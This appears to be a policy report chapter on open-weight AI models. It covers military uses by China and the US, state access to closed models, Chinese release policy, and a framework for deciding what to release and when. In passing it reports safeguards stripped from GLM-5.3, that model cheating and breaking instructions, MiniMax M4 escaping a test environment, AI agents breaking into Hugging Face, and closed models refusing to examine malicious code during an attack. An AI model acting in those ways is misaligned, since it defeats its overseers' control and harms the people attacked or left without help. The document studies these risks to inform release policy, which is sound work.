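Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An open-weight release lets a military skip the training, so it helps most when a programme has enough chips to run a model but not to train one. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that Chinese military researchers praise DeepSeek because, they say, its models can do advanced reasoning on less advanced domestic processors.

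The Chinese military relies on many contractors for skilled staff. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts 2,857 AI contract awards that the military published in 2023 and 2024. They went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still led overall, but the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, found that private companies won most of the contracts for tools built on DeepSeek. Open weights probably help such companies, because a small contractor can adapt a finished model for military use without having trained one.

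### Military uses of open models

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military question-answering tool, ChatBIT, on an early version of Meta's Llama. Some of them worked at institutes under the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military. They had retrained the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records, which is very little for a language model, and hadn't said whether the tool had entered service. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorised, but it had no way to take the weights back.

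Three days after that report, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. One contractor, Scale AI, announced a version called Defense Llama the same day. A year later, *Wired* reported that US military contractors were testing OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models for use on sensitive military computers. Open-weight models suit such computers because they can run without a connection to the developer. These announcements and trials don't show how much the US military now relies on the models.

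After DeepSeek released R1, Chinese military buyers began asking for DeepSeek by name. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens of notices over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek, though Reuters couldn't verify all the tenders the think tank had seen.

By 2026 China's military was asking for a wider range of models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the purchasing records the investigators found. The table also includes a notice from Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

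| Date of notice | Models named | What the military wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model to adapt and run on an office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Help with writing software and building agents, without internet access | IANS |
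| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations | IANS |

Both notices for training ranges ask for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so they may describe the same project or copy the same specification.

A tender shows only what a military wants to buy, and even after a supplier wins the contract, the product may arrive late, work badly or go unused. The House committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

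Research papers are even weaker evidence. A team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but Reuters couldn't verify the claim. The closest thing to a fielded weapon is the P60, a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. It can reportedly carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 kilometres per hour. Party officials promoted it as a showcase, but that doesn't establish that any military unit uses it.

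The reported uses are more ordinary. A senior engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighter jets said his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese police forces mostly use it to draft documents.

PLA specialists also disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Researchers at an artillery academy judged DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles and said its V3 model sometimes gave unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others worried that an opponent could study the public parts of the system and learn to manipulate it. Opponents can practise on a copy of any open-weight model an army fields, although further training makes the army's version somewhat different.

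The DeepSeek tenders are also weaker evidence about openness than they seem, because DeepSeek is a Chinese company and its government could probably obtain the weights even if nobody else could. Open release mainly makes it easier for individual units and small contractors to use the model without asking. ChatBIT is the clearer case of openness helping a foreign military, because Meta did not intend to supply the PLA.

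### How states get closed models

Governments can still get a closed model, most simply by paying for it. In July 2025 the US defence department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A contract gives the developer some say over how the customer uses the model, which Meta doesn't have over a downloaded copy of Llama.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US defence department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the defence department six months to phase them out. The department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the height of the dispute.

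Anthropic's terms therefore had an effect, since the government chose to replace its supplier rather than ignore them. But they restricted one company's product more than they restricted the government. Such terms would restrict a government much more if every leading developer insisted on them, or if no open-weight model could do the job. The phase-out period suggests that even a government with other suppliers needs time to switch.

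The US government can also see closed models before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give it access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in *Lawfare* argued that the result was licensing in practice, partly because OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Early access can help officials prepare defences against a new model, but it also lets them learn what the model could do for their own cyber operations. Outsiders can't check how officials divide their effort between the two, because by November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

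The government can also force a developer to withdraw a closed model, as it did with Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until 1 July. Although a closed developer can bind its customers through its terms, the state where it operates can change who those customers are.

Foreign militaries can't sign such contracts, but they can use closed models through ordinary accounts. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, most of them gathered by the Jamestown Foundation. In one 2025 paper, researchers in a PLA cyber unit described having OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise sensitive military code. They then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude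 3 Haiku to write training data for a tool that monitors social media. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access in China and watches for violations, but neither measure prevented this use.

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were old or small models by then. The papers don't show that either tool entered service, but they do show how a military can get a lasting benefit from a model it isn't allowed to use. Anthropic warned that models trained this way may lose the original's safeguards. Anthropic's terms can cut off future answers but have no effect on a model already trained on past ones.

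States may also steal model weights. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, a former US homeland security official said that China's spy ministry would now be "looking at frontier model companies" (Defense One, 2026). Theft would give a government the same files as an open release, but the public and rival governments wouldn't get them.

### Whether openness leaves less to seize

Bostrom thought openness could make it harder for a government to take over AI development. If a company's methods and code are public, people in many countries can build on them, so a government that nationalises the company gets less that others don't already have. Openness might also encourage a culture in which researchers resist state control. But openness about capabilities has the opposite effect, because a government can see from published results when and where to step in.

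The leading American developers now do roughly the opposite of what that argument recommends to someone who fears nationalisation. They publish test scores for each new model but keep its weights and training methods secret. The scores and early access to models help the government identify which company to take over, and the secret weights and methods make the company worth taking over.

Even when developers publish their methods, a government could seize the most valuable asset, the largest data centres, and run those methods there while publishing nothing itself. If computing power is the main limit on who can compete at the frontier, as Epoch AI found, open papers could not cancel that advantage. Publishing weights does more to help rivals, because those who lack the chips for training can still run the finished model.

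Openness also involves a trade-off that Bostrom doesn't spell out. The more a developer publishes, the less a government needs to seize, because it can download what it wants. Publishing prevents the government from having the work to itself, but the developer can no longer refuse to share it. Whether that is an improvement depends mainly on which government one has in mind. Someone worried about a single state gaining a monopoly has reason to favour release, but someone worried that many states will build dangerous systems has reason to oppose it.

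Bostrom thinks the value of government control depends on who would otherwise control advanced AI, and a private company with a secret model may be no easier for the public to restrain than a government.

### Publishing safety methods and keeping capabilities private

*Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a forum essay, accepts that states will run secret AI programmes. To make those programmes safer, it proposes that governments publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, but keep their capability research secret. If the United States discovered a better way to detect deceptive answers and classified it, for example, its rivals would go on building less safe systems, and an accident in one of those systems could still harm Americans. The essay argues that publishing the method would make both sides much safer, while the United States would give up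 very little of its lead in capability.

Suppose country A has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and country B has an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one loses control is 28%. Now suppose A invents a safety method that halves the risk for any country that uses it.

| What happens | Risk in A | Risk in B | Chance of at least one loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new method | 10% | 20% | 28% |
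| A keeps the method secret | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| A publishes it and B adopts it | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| B adopts it, then deploys a second system just as risky | 5% | 19% | 23% |

Publishing reduces risk far more than secrecy does, provided that B uses the method and doesn't take more chances as a result. In the last row, B trusts its systems enough to run two instead of one, which removes nearly all the benefit of publishing.

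That response is quite likely, and it weakens the essay's claim that alignment methods "don't help you win wars". The artillery academy complained that DeepSeek gave unstable advice, and even DeepSeek's supporters elsewhere in Chinese defence research want it to pass military-grade verification before anyone relies on it. A published method that made a model steadier and more obedient would remove one of the main reasons for keeping it out of a command centre. It could also make the model more useful to a repressive government. One of the essay's own concerns is that AI could free dictators from their dependence on workers, soldiers and informers, and an aligned system would do that better than an unreliable one.

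The essay answers the objection that methods such as human feedback also improve capability. It treats this spillover as a matter of degree and places monitoring systems, tests and interpretability tools near the safe end. For methods that aid both safety and capability, it recommends redacting the details that would help capability research, and accepts a small downside where that is impossible. This is close to Bostrom's view of openness about safety techniques.

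A better way to sort the methods is by what a military could do with them. Tests that reveal when a model is deceiving its operators and reports of how a safeguard failed mostly give a commander reasons to delay deploying a model, while a training method that makes the model follow orders more reliably gives the commander a reason to deploy it. Both kinds of work can reduce the risk of losing control, but publishing the tests and failure reports is safer.

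It is also uncertain whether secret programmes would adopt the methods. There is some evidence that companies adopt methods from other organisations. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk policy that refers to danger categories from a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But DeepSeek has to reassure customers and regulators, while a classified programme can ignore a good method without outsiders knowing.

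The essay concedes that state agencies won't publish their own methods voluntarily. It proposes that legislatures require them to, with an independent authority to decide what counts as alignment and inspections modelled on those for nuclear material. These rules would be hard to enforce because AI software is much easier to hide than a reactor. For now, the more useful part of the proposal is for companies and universities to publish tests and monitoring methods. They can do this today without enforcement, and governments can use the published work without admitting it.

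### China's policy on open release

The Chinese government encourages open release while keeping the power to stop it. In a speech in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness" and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials want both and haven't decided how to balance them. Officials could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so they evidently didn't consider those releases an unacceptable risk.

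Open release appeals to the Chinese government because it puts Chinese technology into companies around the world, helps Chinese developers attract investors and staff, and undercuts American firms that charge high prices. It also helps developers who lack the chips to serve all their users while training the next model, because users can run the released model on their own machines. The House committees call this a deliberate strategy, citing a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" and state researchers who wrote of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The committees' chairmen want to restrict Chinese models, so they have reason to stress the passages that sound most calculated. The policy could also benefit foreign users, even if it is meant to increase Chinese influence.

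Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, judged that support substantial but saw no guarantee that it would continue. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end it, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely and the strongest models can need hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if open models became a serious cyber threat to China itself.

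During 2026 the Chinese government began preparing for tighter control. By early July officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) noted later that month that Washington was preparing its own measures against Chinese AI companies, so both governments were moving against the same models for different reasons. In October Beijing proposed new export controls. The opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) interpreted them as a sign that China could cut off the supply, not that it had decided to.

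The most likely result is a middle course, which Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* calls tiered governance. Companies have started to do this on their own. DeepSeek will now decide separately whether to offer a model online and whether to release its weights. MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model after finding that M4 could break some modern encryption schemes and escape a locked test environment. It will offer those capabilities only to a limited set of approved Chinese research institutions, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

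Tiered release is a reasonable precaution against criminals. But if any of the institutions given the stronger version work for the military, the Chinese state will have that version while foreign users can download only the weaker one. The state will also benefit from whatever those users publish about the weaker version. Tiered release can therefore increase the one-way flow of open work into closed programmes, even though it makes the public version safer.

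### How an outsider could detect absorption

Procurement notices are the most useful evidence because they give a date, a buyer and sometimes a model. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 to learn what kinds of AI the military wanted. An analyst can look for a request that names an open model, then for a contract award, a delivery, a training exercise and a unit that uses the system. Each step is stronger evidence of actual use than the last, but in most public cases the evidence stops at the request.

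The number of notices naming a model is a poor measure of how much a military relies on it. The PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, so dozens of mentions of DeepSeek in six months amount to roughly one notice in 100,000. The military may use the model very little, or its important projects may never appear on a public website. The Emerging Technology Observatory acknowledges that open sources give limited visibility. A military that knows foreign analysts read its tenders can also stop naming models in them.

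Contacts between a developer and a military are another sign. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

A halt in publication can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. An analyst could similarly watch for AI researchers who stop publishing after joining a state laboratory. The sign was clearer in 1942, when physicists normally published their results. Leading AI companies now keep their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a researcher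 who stops publishing may just have joined one of them.

Developers see very little of what governments and militaries do with open models. The site that hosts a model can count downloads, but one person can download it and copy the files to an isolated network, where the developer can't track them. With a closed model, the developer can at least search its records for suspicious accounts. That search is the most likely way to catch a military while it is still collecting the model's answers for its own programme.

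Even a confirmed case doesn't show how much a release contributed, since the military might have used something else. The notice requesting help with medical records allowed either DeepSeek or Qwen, so withholding one of them would have made little difference to that project. A tender that required a single foreign model, with no domestic substitute, would be much stronger evidence that the model's release had given the military something it couldn't otherwise get.

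## Deciding what to release, to whom and when

A laboratory that has finished a project can usually release several things: a paper, code, a set of tests, tools and perhaps a model's weights. It can give each to different people on different dates. A sensible way to decide has six steps.

1. List the parts that the laboratory could release separately.
2. Estimate how much risk and how much benefit each part would add to what people already have.
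3. If the part is a model, test the most dangerous version that a determined misuser could make from it.
4. Choose the narrowest access that still secures the benefit.
5. Set a date and give the reason for it.
6. Write down what would change the decision.

A laboratory has to list the items it could release before deciding on each one. If it judges them as one package, it may release the model's weights to share a useful test, or withhold the test to avoid releasing the weights. It also has to test the model before releasing any weights, because it can't recall them if the results are bad.

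### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

For the first step, Bostrom offers a separate verdict on most of the things a developer can be open about.

| Kind of openness | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good, if it reveals little else | Outsiders can add their work and an independent view |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | It helps projects with widely attractive aims and builds trust between rivals |
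| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but the race may intensify |
| Science and source code | Good for now, bad near the end of the race | The benefits spread sooner, but leads get shorter |

He gives no separate verdict on data or weights. The most immediate problem with releasing weights is misuse, which can begin the same day.

People also disagree about who should be told about AI capabilities. Some technocrats would tell only experts and officials, because they think public argument over genetically modified crops held back a useful technology in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy answer that the stakes are too high to leave decisions to programmers, chief executives and government insiders.

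Whether it is good to release science and code openly depends on timing. Publishing ideas long before the last stage of the race brings their benefits sooner and does little harm later, so a project could publish openly at first and stop when its work begins to matter for that stage.

A project that keeps the right to close gives up one of the main reasons for being open, because it can't guarantee to people who fear a monopoly that it will share advanced AI. Bostrom lists other ways to give rivals a stake in one another's success, including cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures and pledges to collaborate. For example, a company that owns a tenth of the winning developer gains from the win even if the winner never publishes its code.

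A developer can also limit the damage to its credibility by announcing in advance what would make it stop publishing. It could say, for instance, that it will stop publishing training methods once its models do a large share of its research. Outsiders can then tell a planned closure from a broken promise. If Amodei is right that AI systems are already helping to build their successors, it is probably time to stop publishing training methods.

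### Marginal risk

The second step uses the idea of marginal risk from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that a release should be judged by the risk it adds beyond that posed by existing models and tools. In its framework, the analyst names a specific threat, estimates how large it is without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence of what open models add, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainty and assumptions. For example, a study showing that a chatbot can explain how a virus spreads is poor evidence of marginal risk unless it also checks what people could learn from a search engine.

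Kapoor and colleagues found that most research on misuse hadn't made the full comparison. In their own examples, they judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They judged the added risk of fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date, because open-weight models couldn't build working attacks in 2024 and some now can.

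The comparison also has to include what would happen later. Suppose a released model causes extra harm of h a month and brings extra benefits of b a month until somebody else releases an equivalent, t months later. In total, the release adds

(b − h)t

Developers often defend a release by saying that a rival will soon publish something just as good. In June 2026, for example, Uren (2026) argued that advances in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Claude Mythos moot. If that is right, t is small, and a release adds little benefit or harm. But t doesn't affect whether b is larger than h, so a rival's imminent release makes the decision less important without making release the better choice.

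Judging releases by marginal risk works badly when many developers do it one after another. Suppose the best open-weight model succeeds in 10% of simulated attacks, and each developer may release a model that succeeds up to 5 percentage points more often than the best one available. After six releases, the rate could reach 40% even though every developer followed the rule.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks, according to CAISI. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI then rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. GLM-5.3 scored 4% on one test of taking full control of a program, on which GLM-5.2 had scored zero.

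One remedy is to compare each release with the level on a fixed date as well as with the latest model. In the example, a limit of 10 points above January's level would stop the third release. But if only one developer keeps to the limit, it protects nobody once competitors have passed it, so the limit has to come from a regulator or an agreement. A single developer can at least publish both comparisons.

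### Testing the version a misuser would build

Refusals help protect a closed model from misuse, but they matter much less for an open-weight model because anyone can modify its files. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, estimates that removing GLM-5.3's restrictions costs about $1,200. A developer releasing open weights therefore needs to test the version of the model that a capable and patient misuser would end up with.

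Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could be made. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology tasks, using web browsing, and at hacking exercises, using tools to write and run code. The modified model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both fields. It was slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models but didn't substantially advance the frontier.

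The test was much better evidence than a count of refusals, but someone who wants to misuse the model can keep a copy of the weights indefinitely and later use better tools than OpenAI's researchers had. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to act alone. A model that fails a dangerous task today may complete it next year with a better harness. The developer should therefore require the modified model to fail by a wide margin. The developer can rerun the test a year later with newer tools to learn whether that margin was wide enough.

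Developers also need to test how a model behaves when nobody intends harm. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks and that, in separate evaluations, it broke its instructions. The developer of a closed model can watch for this behaviour and correct it for every customer at once, but users who download a model's weights have to notice it themselves.

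### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the weights

If people can remove a model's refusals, a developer can try to limit the dangerous knowledge the model has in the first place. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering training data and training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A keyword search picked out documents that might concern biological threats, and a classifier then decided which of them to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

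They tested the models on about 1,200 multiple-choice questions covering knowledge that someone would need before trying to make a biological weapon. The filtered models did little better than guessing, with no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then retrained the models on text related to biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, covering 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards that developers add after training have rarely held for more than a few dozen steps.

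But the questions cover background knowledge, so the scores don't directly measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that a person or a search tool gives it. Filtering therefore protects best against a user who doesn't know what to look for.

The filter also has to be strict enough to work without removing ordinary science. Anthropic had a classifier score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a chosen threshold. This cut the model's above-chance score on harmful knowledge by about a third, with no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose. A lower threshold would remove more dangerous material, but also more biology and chemistry that students and doctors need.

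Filtering is less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as writing the program. But some of a model's hacking ability comes from deliberate training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. A developer that plans to release weights could skip that practice.

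A newer method keeps the dangerous knowledge but stores it separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, which the research company AE Studio and Anthropic call GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The model has a main set of weights plus an extra module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. During training, text about virology changes only the virology module. The developer can later delete that module, leaving a model that behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the material.

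GRAM suits a policy of giving different people different access. A developer could release the main weights to everyone and keep the version with the virology module on its own servers, where approved vaccine researchers could use it. Training a separate filtered model for every combination of four sensitive subjects would take 16 training runs, while GRAM approximates all 16 models with one run.

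The experiments covered models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is 560 times as large as the biggest model tested. In a press release, AE Studio says the removal held even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in, though the company has an interest in the method's success. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it hasn't used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. A very capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from what remains, and experiments on small models can't show whether this would happen. For now, these methods can lower the risk of a release but can't replace the worst-case test.

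### Choosing the access and the date

The fourth step starts from the benefit the laboratory wants, because different benefits require different access. Checking a model for sycophancy requires only the ability to send prompts, while altering its activations requires the weights or a service that exposes the activations.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still control | Main weakness |
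|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Run, study and modify the model without permission | Nothing after the download | A mistake is permanent |
| Delayed release | The same, but later | Everything until the date | It gains little if defenders don't use the time |
| Structured access | Whatever the conditions allow, from prompts to retraining | Who has access and for how long | The developer chooses its own critics |
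| Safety tools alone | Test and monitor other models | The model itself | Outsiders can't check the tools on the developer's strongest model |

Structured access can fail the people it is meant for. Foerster says some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models. Hall reports that the models refused to examine some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead. This is a good argument for having an open model available in an emergency. A closed developer could have met the same need by approving Hugging Face in advance for a version with fewer restrictions, but nobody can arrange that during an attack.

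Some benefits require open weights. AISI, a government body that doesn't sell models, says its transparency team does some work that needs open weights, and that users value a model that no provider can change or withdraw.

The release of GLM-5.3 shows that a delay can be too short. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. One analyst told the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason to delay an open release. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

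Eleven days might be enough to find a few flaws and tell the affected companies, but many machines stay unpatched for much longer. The safeguards that Z.ai had time to strengthen also failed in most of Anthropic's tests. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April gave defenders a longer head start of about 20 weeks before the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

A laboratory should keep waiting as long as another month's delay reduces the expected harm by more than it reduces the benefit. Once it no longer does, the laboratory should release only if the remaining benefit is larger than the remaining harm. To apply this rule, the laboratory has to specify what will happen during the delay. If nobody is going to patch software, build a filter or prepare a vaccine, waiting postpones the benefit without reducing the harm.

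In the last step, the laboratory writes down its estimates, the observations that would prove them wrong, and a date for reviewing them. This record can't undo a release of weights, but it can change the next one. Having the record also makes it harder for a company to invent a safety reason later for a decision it made to protect its sales.

### The open-weights dispute of July to September 2026

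On 24 July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published an open letter. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has the text and the first 25 signatories, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has a much longer list that includes Google. Hugging Face and Modal, which OpenAI's agents had just broken into, both signed.

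The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They accept that nobody can control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they say attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They want the government to give researchers and start-ups more computing power, tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms", and avoid premature restrictions.

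On 27 July Anthropic published a reply in which Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban that applied to American businesses wouldn't stop criminals, who are unlikely to operate as legitimate businesses. It also wouldn't address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, because the most dangerous of those might be a secret military model. He wants limits on chips and industrial-scale distillation to address that danger, and mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to address misuse.

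Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its call for targeted rules on distillation. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where defences are slow.

So neither side wanted a ban, and they mainly disagreed about what has to happen before a release. The letter's standard of demonstrated harm is reasonable for models too weak to cause a catastrophe. For a model that might help someone start a pandemic, the demonstration would come after the weights had spread, when nobody could act on it. Amodei's tests would come in time, but they need a threshold that regulators can defend, and he admits they would have to be global to work. Both sides also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run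 open models and Anthropic loses customers to those models.

On 29 September Anthropic published its report on GLM-5.3. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, gives the main figures.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
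| Full control of open-source programs (100 tasks) | 4% | 6% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a separate trial, one researcher left GLM-5.3 to examine a widely used browser for a day and spent under an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do, though they add that defenders can use the same abilities.

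Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubted that the harm would be so great. In early October he argued that the weights had been out for over a month with little public evidence of damage, and that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up attacks without causing a disaster. A wave of critical flaws and reported break-ins followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He notes that Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that steals files from Firefox users, but that an attacker would still have to get people to visit such a page. His publication, Interconnects AI, had signed the July letter.

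The first few weeks after a release provide only weak evidence about its effect on attacks. Attackers may keep a useful flaw secret for months, and a rise in published flaws can mean that defenders are finding them first. No public investigation has shown how many of October's break-ins involved GLM-5.3. Lambert's evidence counts against the prediction of immediate collapse, but not against the claim that attacks will become more common.

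Other independent commentators were more concerned with who controls AI. Newsroom America (2026) reported in October that Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks preventing a mass concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August were already Chinese open-weight models.

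Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should build safer open-weight models instead of leaving the market to China. Under this proposal, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose models met performance and safety standards. Closed developers could also sell others the right to distil their models. Hedlin also argues that common rules would be easier to negotiate if both countries had strong open models to regulate.

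This plan could improve the models that most businesses use and give developers a reason to pay for filtering and worst-case tests. It would do much less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker can ignore the safer American model and download the most dangerous one available. Safer open models would hinder attackers only if nearly every developer near the frontier, including those in China, adopted the same safeguards.

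### One laboratory with three things to release

Suppose a laboratory's newest model is three months ahead of the best open-weight model. Besides the weights, the laboratory has a suite of tests that detect whether a model behaves better when there are signs that it is being watched. It also has an interpretability tool that finds hidden knowledge in a finished model and identifies useless training examples. Removing those examples cuts the computing power needed for training by 20%.

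The laboratory first lists the tool's two functions separately. It then estimates how each publication would change the safety margin. If developers' computing power grows fourfold each year, getting the same result with 20% less is worth about two months of growth. The other numbers below are the laboratory's guesses.

| What it publishes | Safety methods arrive sooner by | Dangerous capability arrives sooner by | Change in safety margin |
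|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 0.5 months | 0.05 months | +0.45 months |
| Whole interpretability tool | 1 month | 2 months | −1 month |
| Inspection function only | 0.8 months | 0.1 months | +0.7 months |

The test suite has low marginal risk, because a test for deceptive behaviour mostly gives people reasons to delay a model. It has no weights to test for misuse, but the laboratory still checks that the tasks don't teach anything dangerous. The benefit is largest if every developer can run the suite, and nothing narrower than open publication would allow that. The exact questions are an exception, because developers could train on them and make the scores meaningless. The laboratory therefore publishes the method, the code and half of the questions immediately, and gives the other half to an independent evaluator. It records that it will replace the questions if models start to do much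 better on the public half than on the private one.

Suppose, however, that the tasks came with automatic scoring and developers could use them to train more capable agents. If that brought dangerous capability forward by more than half a month, publishing the suite would shorten the safety margin, and the laboratory should instead give it only to evaluators.

Publishing the whole interpretability tool would reduce the safety margin by a month, even though the tool's main purpose is safety. To test whether its inspection and training functions are separate, the laboratory asks a team that knows only the inspection function to try to rebuild the training method. If the team fails after a few weeks, the laboratory publishes the inspection function immediately. It keeps the training function private and reviews that choice every six months. Keeping the method private doesn't prevent all of the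 harm, because the laboratory could still use it to speed up its own models, so it also has to decide whether to do that.

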